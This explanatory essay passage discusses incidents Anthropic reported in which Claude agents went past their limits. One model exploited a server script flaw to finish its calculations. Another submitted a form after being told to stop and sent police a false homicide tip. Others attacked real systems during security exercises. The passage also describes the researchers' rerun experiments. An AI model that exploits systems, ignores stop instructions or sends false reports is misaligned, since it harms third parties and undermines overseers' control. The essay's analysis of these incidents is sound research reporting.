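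The cases differ too much for one explanation. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to complete its calculations. An observer would expect this kind of detour from an agent steering towards a finished task, and a memorised response is unlikely to have fitted that particular server. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. A mistake about the website explains this better than a goal or a habit does.

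The same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. Search Engine Journal reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions did not clearly rule out sending the tip, and the model may have sent it out of a habit of filling in any form it finds on a page.

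Anthropic published these cases because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents stop at a restriction. They are also hard to use as a test of the controller model, since everyone who explains them already knows what happened.

Experiments on more serious incidents came closer to a real test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. The company first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. Its researchers later went back to particular points in the records, edited the evidence the model had seen, and reran it from there.

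If a false belief fully explained the attacks, better evidence should have stopped them. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. So unclear permission explains a good part of Opus 4.7's behaviour and much less of Mythos 5's.

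Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. An observer who assumed that each model was trying to complete its task could have predicted that it would keep going after a setback. But both had much the same task, so the observer could not have predicted from that assumption that doubts about permission would hold one model back, or that hints of real harm would hardly affect the other.
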